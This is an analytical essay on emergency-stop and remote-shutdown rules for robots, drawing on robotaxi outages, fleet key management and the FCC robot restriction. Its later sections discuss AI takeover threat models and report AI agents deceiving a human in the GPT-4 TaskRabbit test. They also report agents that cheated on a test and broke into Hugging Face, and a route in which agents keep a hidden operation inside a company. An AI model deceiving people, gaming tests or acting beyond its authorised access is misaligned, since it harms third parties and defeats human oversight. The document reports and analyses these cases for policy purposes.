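Leaving the power on is also dangerous. When a humanoid starts to lose its balance, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to recover. If it recovers, the legs push that energy into the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds, but Brooks explains that if it falls anyway, the legs swing through the air with that energy and hit whatever is in the way. The motors should therefore stop driving the legs once a fall is certain, but not before, and the robot's software has to detect when that is.

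### How manufacturers are trying to solve it

The simplest method is to keep people away from the robot. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. In a comment on his essay, someone who appears to work for Agility Robotics, the American maker of a humanoid called Digit, replies that regulators already accept physical separation for ordinary robots, which work in cells that people do not enter while the robots are moving. The commenter estimates that a robot will be able to leave the cell and work safely near people in a factory within 24 months, and considers this estimate conservative. Brooks, who once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, tells readers not to expect this soon.

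A cell keeps people away from the robot, so cutting the power is fairly safe because the robot can't fall on anyone. But a cell also removes much of the reason for building a humanoid, which is to work in places designed for people. For example, a robot that helps an elderly person out of bed can't be kept in a cell.

A robot can also kneel, sit or lie down before it loses power. This is a category 1 stop with a longer delay, which is harmful if the robot is crushing someone's hand. A designer could reduce that harm by stopping the arms at once and powering only the legs until the robot is down. The greater weakness is that the robot needs working balance software and motors to get down safely. If either caused the emergency, the descent may fail, and a timed power cut will then drop the robot.

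Some designers change the robot's shape instead. Brooks expects that "humanoid" robots will soon have wheels in place of feet, and he considers wheeled robots inherently safer because losing power does not make them fall on people. This assumes a broad base, since a robot balancing on two wheels can also fall. ThreeHalves, the rescue robot with fail-safe brakes and pin locks, is more than six feet tall, but its four feet make it much more likely than a biped to stay upright once its joints lock. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* reports that its makers are not developing it as an autonomous robot. This shows that the stopping problem comes from the robot's body and would exist even with a human at the controls.

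### Driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut

A driverless car does not fall over when it stops, and a gentle stop is usually safe for its passengers. The stop can still endanger other people, as events in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed.

A fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 of them stalled, but that figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could have stopped several times. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car manually.

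At least three of the cars directly hindered the emergency services. SFCTA reports that they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo's representative told the state regulator that there had been a "small number of instances" of obstruction, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). This is consistent with the city's count of three but gives little indication of how serious the obstructions were.

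When the cars stopped during the power cut, nobody had ordered them to. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. They caused little trouble in the first hours, but in the evening the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Waymo then suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

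Each car stopped and asked remote staff for help when it was unsure, as a cautious designer would want. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause did not appear to be a software failure in the cars, and called it an "operational management failure". The distinction is useful, but the cars were programmed to wait in the road, and Waymo has since changed the software. It is giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue for remote staff, but it also means that humans will check fewer of the crossings.

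Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a car that cannot continue its trip should reach a safe state called a "minimal risk condition". Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that a stop should have to meet some minimum standard to count as one. A level 4 car is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If it merely pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs at level 3, where the system still depends on a person to take over. He also noticed that some of the Waymo robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars in the right order.

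An emergency stop that left a car in its lane would cause the same obstruction. A shutdown rule for vehicles would therefore have to require the vehicle to stop and specify where.

### Why moving machines suit specialised rules

Dangerous motion is usually visible. A worker who sees an arm swinging towards somebody can press the stop button without knowing whether the cause is a worn sensor, a programming error or an intruder on the network. The danger is also confined to a limited area. European Union rules call the area in or around a machine where a person is at risk the "danger zone", and an engineer can measure it and fence it off.

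A manufacturer can also say in advance what a safe state would be. A fixed arm is safe when it is standing still with the brakes on and the load secure. A humanoid might be safe when it is kneeling or lying without power and nobody is underneath. A driverless car is safe when it is parked outside the traffic lanes. An inspector could check these descriptions, but they differ so much that a law requiring every robot to "switch off" would be dangerous for some of them. A better rule would require the manufacturer to state the safe state for each type of machine and prove that the machine can reach it. Where machines use public streets, the fire service and the city should help define the safe state, since Waymo's cars were not in a safe place for an ambulance route.

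The cut-off is also easy to test. An inspector can press the button, measure how far and for how long the machine keeps moving, and check that it stays still afterwards. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to design machinery so that users can test its safety functions where applicable. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing rules for robots fit autonomous, continuously learning machines badly, because such machines challenge established testing methods. This is a serious problem for predicting what a robot will do, but it matters much less for testing a relay in the motor circuit, because the relay doesn't learn. The paper also reports that attackers can persuade some AI-controlled robots to ignore their safety limits and run into people. The relay would stop those robots too.

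Humanoids are the main exception. If a robot must kneel before it can safely lose power, a safe stop depends on the software that controls its balance, so the cut-off is no longer fully independent of the computer. The EU regulation already requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and can keep changing their behaviour. This requirement would probably cover a kneeling routine that keeps learning after the sale, but it might not cover one that the manufacturer trained once and then left unchanged, even though a person standing next to the robot would depend on it just as much.

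## Can a whole fleet of robots be stopped by remote order?

An emergency stop button helps only if someone is close enough to press it. Suppose a manufacturer finds a dangerous fault in an update it has already sent to 100,000 robots in homes, hospitals and warehouses. If 1,000 technicians each switch off ten robots a day, the job takes ten days. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on the safety of AI-controlled machines, expect that having to visit robots in person may limit how quickly anyone can shut down a fleet. A remote order could reach most of the robots in seconds, but it needs a working network and someone with the power to send it.

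### A stop signal or a renewable permission

The two basic designs are a stop signal, which a robot must receive before it will stop, and a renewable permission, like the one proposed for AI chips, which it must keep receiving to stay running.

In both designs, the robot has to tell genuine messages from forgeries, usually by checking a digital signature. The controller signs each message with a secret key. Every robot stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them, so someone who takes one robot apart does not learn how to command the others.

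The designs differ most when the network fails. A robot that waits for a stop signal keeps running, and the controller can't stop it until the connection returns. A robot that needs renewals keeps running until its permission runs out and then stops, even if nobody wanted it to. Someone who blocks the network can therefore keep a fleet running if it relies on stop signals, or halt it if it relies on renewals.

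The European Union's Machinery Regulation already combines the two for machines that a person drives remotely. Such a machine must stop automatically and immediately when it receives a stop signal, and also when it detects no validation signal "within a specified time". The regulation gives no figure. A second or two would make sense for a radio-controlled crane, because after that nobody is in control. A robot that works by itself can go without contact for much longer, which makes the right time harder to choose.

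### 100,000 robots and a lost connection

The cost of each choice is easiest to see with numbers. Assume a fleet of 100,000 robots that depends on one control service. Each robot asks for a new permission every minute, so it nearly always holds one with almost its full time left. Assume also that the whole fleet loses contact at once in these outages, whose frequency is illustrative, not measured:

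- ten outages a year that last 20 minutes each
- three a year that last five hours each
- one every five years that lasts 36 hours

An outage stops the fleet only if it lasts longer than the permission. With one-hour permissions, the robots continue through the 20-minute outages but stop in the longer ones, so there are 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 unwanted mass stoppages a year. With 24-hour permissions, only the 36-hour outage stops them.

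| Design | Longest delay before a stop order takes effect | Unwanted mass stoppages a year | Working time lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signal only | Seconds if the network works; up to 36 hours if it doesn't | 0 | 0 |
| Five-minute permission | 5 minutes | 13.2 | 2.4 million robot-hours |
| One-hour permission | 1 hour | 3.2 | 1.9 million robot-hours |
| 24-hour permission | 24 hours | 0.2 | 240,000 robot-hours |

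Shortening the permission from 24 hours to one hour would stop the fleet up to 23 hours sooner, but it would also raise the number of unwanted mass stoppages over ten years from two to 32. If there were one real emergency in those ten years, the people who work with the robots would see 32 false stops and one real one, and some of them would probably look for ways to switch the system off.

Even 1.9 million lost robot-hours is only about 0.2 per cent of what the fleet could work in a year. The bigger problem is that 100,000 machines stop together, some while lifting a patient or crossing a road. But a fleet with 24-hour permissions can work for up to 2.4 million robot-hours after somebody decides to stop it.

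If each robot renewed its one-hour permission only when the old one ran out, the average delay would fall to about 30 minutes, because the robots would hold permissions of every age. But ten times a year, a 20-minute outage would stop a third of the fleet, some 33,000 robots.

A manufacturer can do better by adding a stop signal and keeping a long permission as a backstop. Most robots then stop within seconds of an order, those out of contact stop within 24 hours, and an unwanted mass stoppage happens once in five years. This works well against accidents but less well against someone who deliberately blocks the stop signal, because the blocker gains the full 24 hours. The permission should therefore last no longer than an unreachable fleet could run without serious harm, which depends heavily on what the robots do.

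### When a fleet loses contact in traffic

One event can cause both an outage and an emergency, though the example treats them as unrelated. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A stop signal might not have arrived that evening, and a short-lived permission might have expired while fire engines were trying to get through.

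Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo remotely ordered its whole fleet to pull over and park that night, and that the cars then returned to their depots in waves. A car can obey such an order only if its driving software still works, so the order would be an unreliable way to deal with a fault in that software.

A lost connection may also have caused a mass stop in Wuhan, China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu halted in traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. Some passengers could not get out for nearly two hours, according to local media reports cited in The Standard's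 *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

The police blamed a system failure and did not elaborate. According to a column on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were, and several following cars ran into them. This is not an official finding. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, after partial service had returned to outlying districts.

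If the column is right, the Wuhan cars behaved like robots whose permission had expired and whose designers had chosen the wrong safe state. The column also describes a draft mandatory Chinese standard that would require a self-driving system to cope by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails. A car with renewable permission could probably meet that standard if it used its last minutes of permission to leave the road, but not if it braked in its lane.

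### Who holds the key

Deshapriya would let only the manufacturer or the owner control the cut-off chip. In a reply beneath Deshapriya's *Safeguarding Humanity*, a reader argues that no number of key-holders is safe. If only a few people hold the key that signs shutdown orders, an attacker can disable or deceive all of them, or they can lose it in a run of accidents, and then nobody can stop the robots. If many people hold it, an attacker will find it much harder to prevent an order, but there are more copies for criminals or hostile states to steal.

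Simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that each key-holder has a 5 per cent chance of being out of reach in an emergency, that each key has a 1 per cent chance a year of falling into the wrong hands, and that these events are independent from one holder to the next.

| Who can send a stop signal | Chance that nobody can send it when needed | Chance a year that a thief can send it |
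|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of five holders | About 1 in 3 million | About 1 in 20 |
| Any three of five holders together | About 1 in 860 | About 1 in 100,000 |

Going from one holder to five makes the order almost impossible to prevent but nearly five times as easy to misuse, as the reader expected. The last row shows a partial solution missing from the reply. Cryptographers can divide the power to sign so that an order is valid only if several holders approve it. On these assumptions, that makes the order both harder to prevent and harder to misuse than it is with a single holder.

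Those odds are too optimistic because they treat the key holders as independent. Five holders at one company share a building, an email system and a chief executive, so one attack or one court order could affect them all. Spreading the keys across several organisations and countries reduces that risk, but then three people in different time zones have to agree that an emergency is real before the robots can be stopped. The 1-in-860 figure also leaves out holders who can be reached but refuse.

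Extra key-holders have the opposite effect when robots need renewable permissions to run. If any one of five holders can renew the permissions, the fleet stops only when all five refuse, and a thief with one key could keep it running. If the holders lose every key, the fleet stops when its permissions expire, whereas a fleet that relies on stop signals would keep running with nobody able to halt it. A law that required only "at least five key-holders" would therefore make fleets that rely on stop signals easier to stop and fleets that rely on renewable permissions harder to stop.

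Giving each owner a key to only their own robot limits the damage from any single theft. The reader doubts that owners would manage their keys well, though, because people have trouble keeping track of their bank passwords. Owners' keys also wouldn't help much in stopping a whole fleet, since 100,000 people would have to hear the warning and act on it. Armed forces may not manage keys well either. The reader says that American nuclear launch codes were probably eight zeros until 1977, a claim the US Air Force has denied.

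### The Oslo bus tests

A remote stop is also dangerous when the wrong person uses it. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and Akershus, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signals could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Newsday dates one of the tests to 14 August.

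Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, to update the software and diagnose faults. The cameras had no internet connection, but the system that controls the battery and power supply could be accessed through the mobile connection, so "in theory" Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus did not have this weakness because it could not receive updates over the air.

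Ruter's account describes the capability to stop a bus this way but does not mention anyone using it. Yutong denies that the capability exists. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company called remote control "technically impossible" and said that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. That is hard to reconcile with the access to the power supply that Ruter describes. Authorities in Britain and Denmark started their own investigations, as heise online's *Can electric buses from China be switched off in Great Britain?* reports.

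The remedies would make a remote shutdown rule difficult to apply. Because the Yutong bus has only one outside connection, Ruter can easily isolate it or hold back incoming messages to inspect them. Ruter is also developing firewalls that keep control local. Singapore's acting transport minister told parliament in January 2026 that the country's public buses accept software updates only from authorised staff on site with a wired connection (RSIS, 2026). These measures protect a bus against hostile orders from abroad, but they could also block or delay a lawful order to stop. If a law required every bus to accept remote shutdown, VDL might have to add a connection to its bus, which had been protected by not having one.

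### The American restriction on foreign robots

The US government has gone further and restricted new foreign robots, partly because someone might control them remotely. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 it added "advanced robotic devices" produced abroad to its Covered List, which lists equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk.

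The agencies quoted in the FCC's notice (2026) believe that attackers can use advanced robots' network connections to manipulate both the robots' data and their physical operation. Hostile actors could use the robots' recordings to watch Americans or to "remotely commandeer the robots". The agencies also object to depending on foreign suppliers at all. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), they cite an incident in which somebody remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000.

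The restriction covers mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged machines. It depends on where a robot is made, not who owns the manufacturer, so it also applies to American companies that build their robots abroad. The Department of War can exempt a model or a whole class. According to the FCC's fact sheet (2026), only new models lose access to the market. Shops may still import and sell models that the FCC has already authorised, and owners may keep using theirs. The restriction does not affect purchases by the federal government.

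The restriction therefore leaves existing remote connections in place. *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that authorised devices may continue to receive security updates until 2029. This is reasonable, since an unpatched robot is easier to attack, but an update connection also gives the manufacturer remote access to the robot.

The FCC's step calls for some caution as evidence of danger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* defends it mainly on security grounds but acknowledges that it also works as industrial policy by giving American manufacturers a protected market. A robot made in Ohio with an equally insecure connection would not be on the list. The home-robot incident is better evidence because it involved actual access to thousands of machines at once.

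The same notice adds foreign-made power inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that a grid uses. The agencies fear that foreign firms could "turn off the inverters" through their remote connections. Switching off enough of them together could destabilise a grid, even though an inverter doesn't walk, grasp or steer. A law requiring manufacturers to build remote shutdown into every robot would create the same power that the agencies fear in foreign hands, and its safety would depend on who could use it.

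### Which problems would follow the rule to computers

Some difficulties come from the robot's body. A stopped car blocks a road, a humanoid may fall, and a technician may have to fetch either one. Alt and colleagues add that a robot that can work on its own hardware could remove its safety devices. A server that loses power stays in its rack, although people who depend on its programs may still suffer.

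The other difficulties come from stopping a machine remotely, so they would remain if the rule covered other computers too. A computer that needs permission every hour will stop in any outage longer than an hour, whether or not it controls a robot. Its key-holders can lose their keys or have them stolen. Its connection gives an attacker a way in, and the controller could learn from the regular renewal requests when the machine is in use, which is part of the privacy problem that Alt and colleagues raise about permanent connections. The Oslo bus and inverter cases also apply beyond robots, since the buses had human drivers and the inverters had no limbs.

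These problems would be more serious for some computers than for others. A large data centre usually has several independent network connections and staff on site, so it could use short permissions with few false stops, and the staff could be telephoned if a signal were blocked. Home computers are more like household robots, because they are scattered and often offline, and their owners sometimes lose passwords. They also far outnumber the 100,000 machines in the example, so a single stolen key could do much more damage.

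A rule confined to robots can avoid most of this by requiring only a local stop button wherever people work beside the machine. Such a button is less useful under a rule aimed at dangerous AI models, because a computer running one looks the same from the outside as a computer running a spreadsheet.

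## Which harms would a robots-only rule miss?

An AI model, however capable, would eventually stop if people didn't keep the power stations running, mine the raw materials for new chips and replace servers when they fail. Robots could end this dependence by doing the work instead, so a law that kept every robot under human control might limit what an AI could do without people. This is the best argument for a robots-only rule, stronger than the simpler claim that an AI without robots can't hurt anybody.

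### The argument from physical work

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics and self-driving cars, argued in his newsletter Understanding AI that a rogue AI would start without manpower, infrastructure or natural resources. He added that few if any robots had the dexterity to fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. An AI that turned on people would therefore be attacking the workers it needs to maintain it.

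In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, imagines a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely if every human died. Such a population would need machines to do everything from mining quartz to etching chips and repairing power plants. She thinks this is plausible within five to ten years.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation for Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

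Cotra and Lee differ mainly over what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids have adequate bodies and poor control software, so better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, because robot hands lack the touch and precision of human ones, and a robot that breaks down after a week can't replace a worker who lasts 30 years. He also doubts that an AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of particular technicians. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

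A rough calculation shows that durability matters a lot here. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running. If the number is 20 million and, generously, one humanoid can replace one person, replacing them all would take 20 million humanoids. Chinese manufacturers now make about 80,000 a year. Suppose that output doubles every year. If the robots last, the total passes 20 million in the eighth year. If each one works for a week and is then scrapped, the number at work is only a fifty-second of the year's output, and it doesn't reach 20 million until the fifteenth year. By then factories would have to build more than a billion robots a year, over ten times the world's output of motor vehicles. Cotra's forecast looks reasonable if the robots last, and Lee's scepticism looks reasonable if they work for only a week.

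A shutdown rule could extend the period of dependence beyond either date. If every robot in the mines and chip factories had a cut-off that no AI could disable, people could still stop the work after robots had taken over the jobs. The rule would have to cover far more than humanoids, because Lee expects specialised machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, to do 95 to 99 per cent of most jobs, with a person carrying the parts or making repairs. It would also have to cover armies, as Deshapriya's rule would but the EU's Machinery Regulation does not. Ajeya Cotra describes a later stage when every country relies on a fully automated military and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

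The narrow rule is also easier to enforce than a rule about software. One of Lee's readers on Understanding AI proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity so that computers would still need people. Another suggested a milder rule under which operators would control repair robots on site rather than over the internet, with perhaps ten robots per operator. The first reader objected that an inspector can see whether a robot has dexterous hands but cannot easily detect a hidden wireless connection. A compulsory cut-off is easier to check than a hidden connection but harder than hands, because an inspector can find and test it only by getting to the robot.

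### Causing a catastrophe and surviving one

Cotra and Lee are discussing whether an AI could carry on without people, which is a separate question from whether it could kill many of them. Cotra thinks AI systems would have to be self-sufficient to drive humanity fully extinct. An AI that tried too early would soon lose its electricity. But a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction, and an AI can cause one without surviving it.

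Suppose an AI helped release a deadly virus. The virus would spread from person to person without any machine to carry it. If so many engineers died that the grid failed, the AI's computers would also stop, but too late to help the people who had died. If enough engineers survived to keep the grid running, the AI might be unaffected.

An AI's dependence on human labour protects people only if the AI has goals that require it to keep running, understands that it needs the people it would harm, and would cause enough harm to interrupt their work. An AI carrying out a short task may meet none of these conditions. This dependence also doesn't protect people from someone who uses an AI to attack them, because the attacker can do the physical work.

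An AI could also keep people alive and make them work. Cotra asks about a society in which robots do most of the physical jobs and people with cameras and earpieces do the rest under an AI's direction. Lee agrees that this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people would be enough, but Lee says it would take far more because the awkward jobs are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person, for example, that person has to be in Chile.

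A few hundred or a few thousand people are easier to find than tens of millions, so if an AI needs only that many, Cotra says, coerced workers or willing defectors become a serious part of any takeover scenario. A shutdown rule for robots would still help in this scenario, because the AI also needs millions of robots. The rule would help much less if the AI replaced human labour with something other than ordinary robots. Cotra thinks a very capable AI might direct people and robots in laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some way like this to replace human labour, but thinks it could take decades.

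### Harm through people

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, argues that an AI would not need robots to seize control. He grants that without them it could produce only words, pictures and sounds, but notes that the most destructive people in history, such as Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, gained power by using words to persuade millions of others to fight for them. An AI that can entice or coerce people could likewise get them to carry out physical acts for it.

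Ord also describes how this might happen. An AI gets onto the internet and hides copies of itself on badly protected computers. It steals money, then uses the money, propaganda or blackmail to recruit people. He points out that human criminals have already done each of these things online. The AI would then resemble a well-funded criminal network that is unusually hard to eliminate, but it would still have to gain control over whole societies. Ord suggests several ways it could do this, including new weapons and the manipulation of world leaders, but this last step is much more speculative than the others.

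Some developers expect their products to have the abilities that Ord describes. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns about "powerful AI" that has no body but can give directions to humans, order materials and direct experiments. In a small early example from 2023, researchers testing GPT-4 before its release had it write to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. The model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The researchers handled the website for it, so the test showed that the model could deceive one person, not that it could run an operation.

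In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems would not have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. Systems of roughly human ability could come to outnumber humans and command more resources, which would give them the advantage if they acted together. Lee responded in the discussion of his article on Understanding AI by asking what an AI would do next if it had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million office workers. He argues that a large factory would need a building permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The people hired to build weapons would work out what they were building, and some would report it. A remote island would have no port or airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment needed to win a world war.

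This is a good reply to the idea that an AI could secretly build an army. It is weaker against an AI that gains influence over an existing army, which is closer to what Ord's dictators did. It is also weak against smaller crimes. Somebody paid to leave a package at a substation needs no permit and may never learn what the job was for. One of Lee's readers makes the same point by noting that he can earn money remotely and use it to hire people in cities he will never visit. He adds that an AI forbidden by law to spend money could still blackmail someone whose email it had read.

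A robots-only rule could miss harm done by people whom an AI has persuaded to act. Another reader doubted that humans are a safe barrier between software and the physical world, given how many have acted on false beliefs, as in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Someone replied that such movements are mostly run by true believers and held together by companionship, which software might struggle to create from nothing. That may be true of mass movements, but a sabotage plot needs only a few people.

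### Harm through infrastructure and ordinary equipment

Software can also act on the physical world through machines that nobody calls robots. In December 2015 attackers got into the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. The attackers were people, and the breakers they opened were ordinary grid equipment. An AI with the same access would have needed no more than they did. The grid software among the five test cases would have the access from the start. (Rules for infrastructure software are one candidate for a scope between robots and all powerful computers.)

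Some systems act through the people who follow their instructions. A reader of Understanding AI imagines a rogue AI in an online retailer's warehouse, where a computer tells staff which items to take off the shelves and pack. The AI could send any product to any address without the staff noticing anything odd. An AI controlling a navigation service could send thousands of human drivers down the same road. The reader argues that such an AI would not have to recruit anyone, because millions of people already take directions from these systems. Someone who replied accepted the examples but could not see how traffic jams and consumer drones would let an AI take over the world. They probably wouldn't, but a jam that stops ambulances can still kill people.

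Connected devices are another route to harm. American agencies fear that foreign firms could switch off solar inverters, and some connected devices are inside patients. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers so that clinics could update software that an intruder might have used to change the pacing or drain the battery. The agency knew of no patient harmed this way. A robots-only rule would not cover pacemakers, and few people would want a shutdown rule to cover them, since a pacemaker's safe state is to keep running.

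Infrastructure often has its own protections, such as manual controls and safety devices like the monitor that overrides conflicting traffic lights. After the attack on Ukraine's power grid, crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. These defences limit the harm, but a robots-only rule would not require them.

### The intrusions of 2026

Until 2026, most discussion of AI agents causing harm on their own initiative was about hypothetical cases. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It logged more than 17,000 events from the intruder's activity,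 but did not yet know which model the agent system used.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. A week later it added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read, and that it had found nothing else of similar severity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that the intrusion reached dozens of Hugging Face servers, limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

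METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated independently. They found that from 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents, running separately, helped one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026).

No robot took part, so a robots-only rule would have given nobody a switch to press. The same is true of the other intrusion of 2026 that bears on scope, the access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anyone who wanted to stop the agents had to stop software or the computers it ran on. (The legislative response therefore concerns orders to shut down computers.)

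The Hugging Face incident shows that a large number of AI agents can do unauthorised damage to another company without bodies or human instructions to do so. The reported damage consisted of exposed data and credentials, servers that had to be rebuilt, and staff working around the clock. The agents were trying to pass a test. Neither incident shows an AI causing mass physical harm, and going from a data breach to a mass killing would take abilities and aims that the Hugging Face incident did not reveal.

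Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In the route she describes, agents keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, draw in newer and more capable models, and gradually gain control of the company's work. By then, governments and armed forces may depend entirely on the company's systems. Her account of this route does not mention robots.

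Readers asked how this could happen soon, since a sudden robot coup or superhuman nanotechnology seemed out of reach within six months. Her six-month forecast covers only the first stage, when agents become able to keep a hidden operation going. "More than halfway" is a judgement about how fast agents' behaviour is worsening, not a measurement, and the last stage requires governments to hand over a great deal of power. Following Lee's advice not to put AI in charge of weapons and key infrastructure would keep events from reaching that stage. A shutdown rule for robots would help only if the armed forces' power depended on robots that someone outside the company could stop.

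The investigation also slightly weakens the argument from physical work. Cotra reports that agents often pressed one another to risk failing their own tasks for the group's benefit, and that several volunteers ended their runs early. Ending one run leaves the model intact, so these agents were not accepting the destruction of everything they ran on. Still, their behaviour is a reason not to assume that an AI will always avoid actions that would shut it down.

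### Robots outside the rule, and models outside the robot

Even where a harm needs robots, the rule may not reach them, because an AI might get robots made without Deshapriya's cut-off chip. How long that would take is disputed. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligent systems could create a robot economy within months. They would convert car factories, which already handle similar components, much as governments converted factories to military production in wartime. Today's robots, directed from a data centre, would do the welding and assembly, or unskilled people would do it with an AI coaching them.

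Lee's experience suggests that robots could spread more slowly. In the conversation with Cotra, he recalls visiting a university campus where Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Six years later, the company was much bigger but its robots still weren't everywhere, although he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Kokotajlo's conversion assumes superintelligent planning and a society that hands over its car factories, so it is poor evidence about the next few years. But it does show the weak point in Deshapriya's delay, which is useful only if people notice the new factories and are willing to stop them.

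Non-compliant robots could also come from an ordinary manufacturer in a country without the rule, or from owners who remove the cut-off, with no rogue AI involved. An AI could then use the robots that were already there.

Shutting down a robot doesn't necessarily shut down the model that directs it. Suppose that a model in a data centre controls a delivery robot and drives it at pedestrians. Pressing the stop button halts the robot, but the model keeps running and can try again within seconds if it has access to a second robot. A fleet-wide stop halts every robot of that make, but the model may be able to use another manufacturer's machines or pay a courier. The first robot's stop circuit also can't alert the second robot's owner that the model is dangerous.

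The same problem arises without any hostile intent. Perlo and colleagues explain that robots inherit the weaknesses of the language models that control them. If several manufacturers build on one model, a single flaw can appear in robots that have nothing else in common. Stop buttons deal with each dangerous movement as it happens, but the flaw remains until somebody repairs or withdraws the model, and a robots-only rule doesn't require anyone to do either.

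### What the narrow rule catches

A robots-only rule works best against accidents, which are also the most ordinary harms. Perlo and colleagues cite reports that industrial injuries rose after AI-controlled robots were introduced, and they imagine a jammed group of robots running people over while trying to free itself. A stop button or a fleet-wide shutdown order can stop these harms whatever their cause.

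In the table, "fully" means that the rule covers every machine needed for the harm. The harm could still happen if nobody presses the button in time or the robot has no safe way to stop.

| Harm | Does a robots-only rule catch it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A robot injures someone through a fault, a mistake or an attack on that robot | Fully | Any injury before the stop |
| A faulty update makes one manufacturer's fleet dangerous | Fully, if the stop reaches every robot | Robots out of contact |
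| A model in a data centre misuses robots | Partly | The model can use other machines or people |
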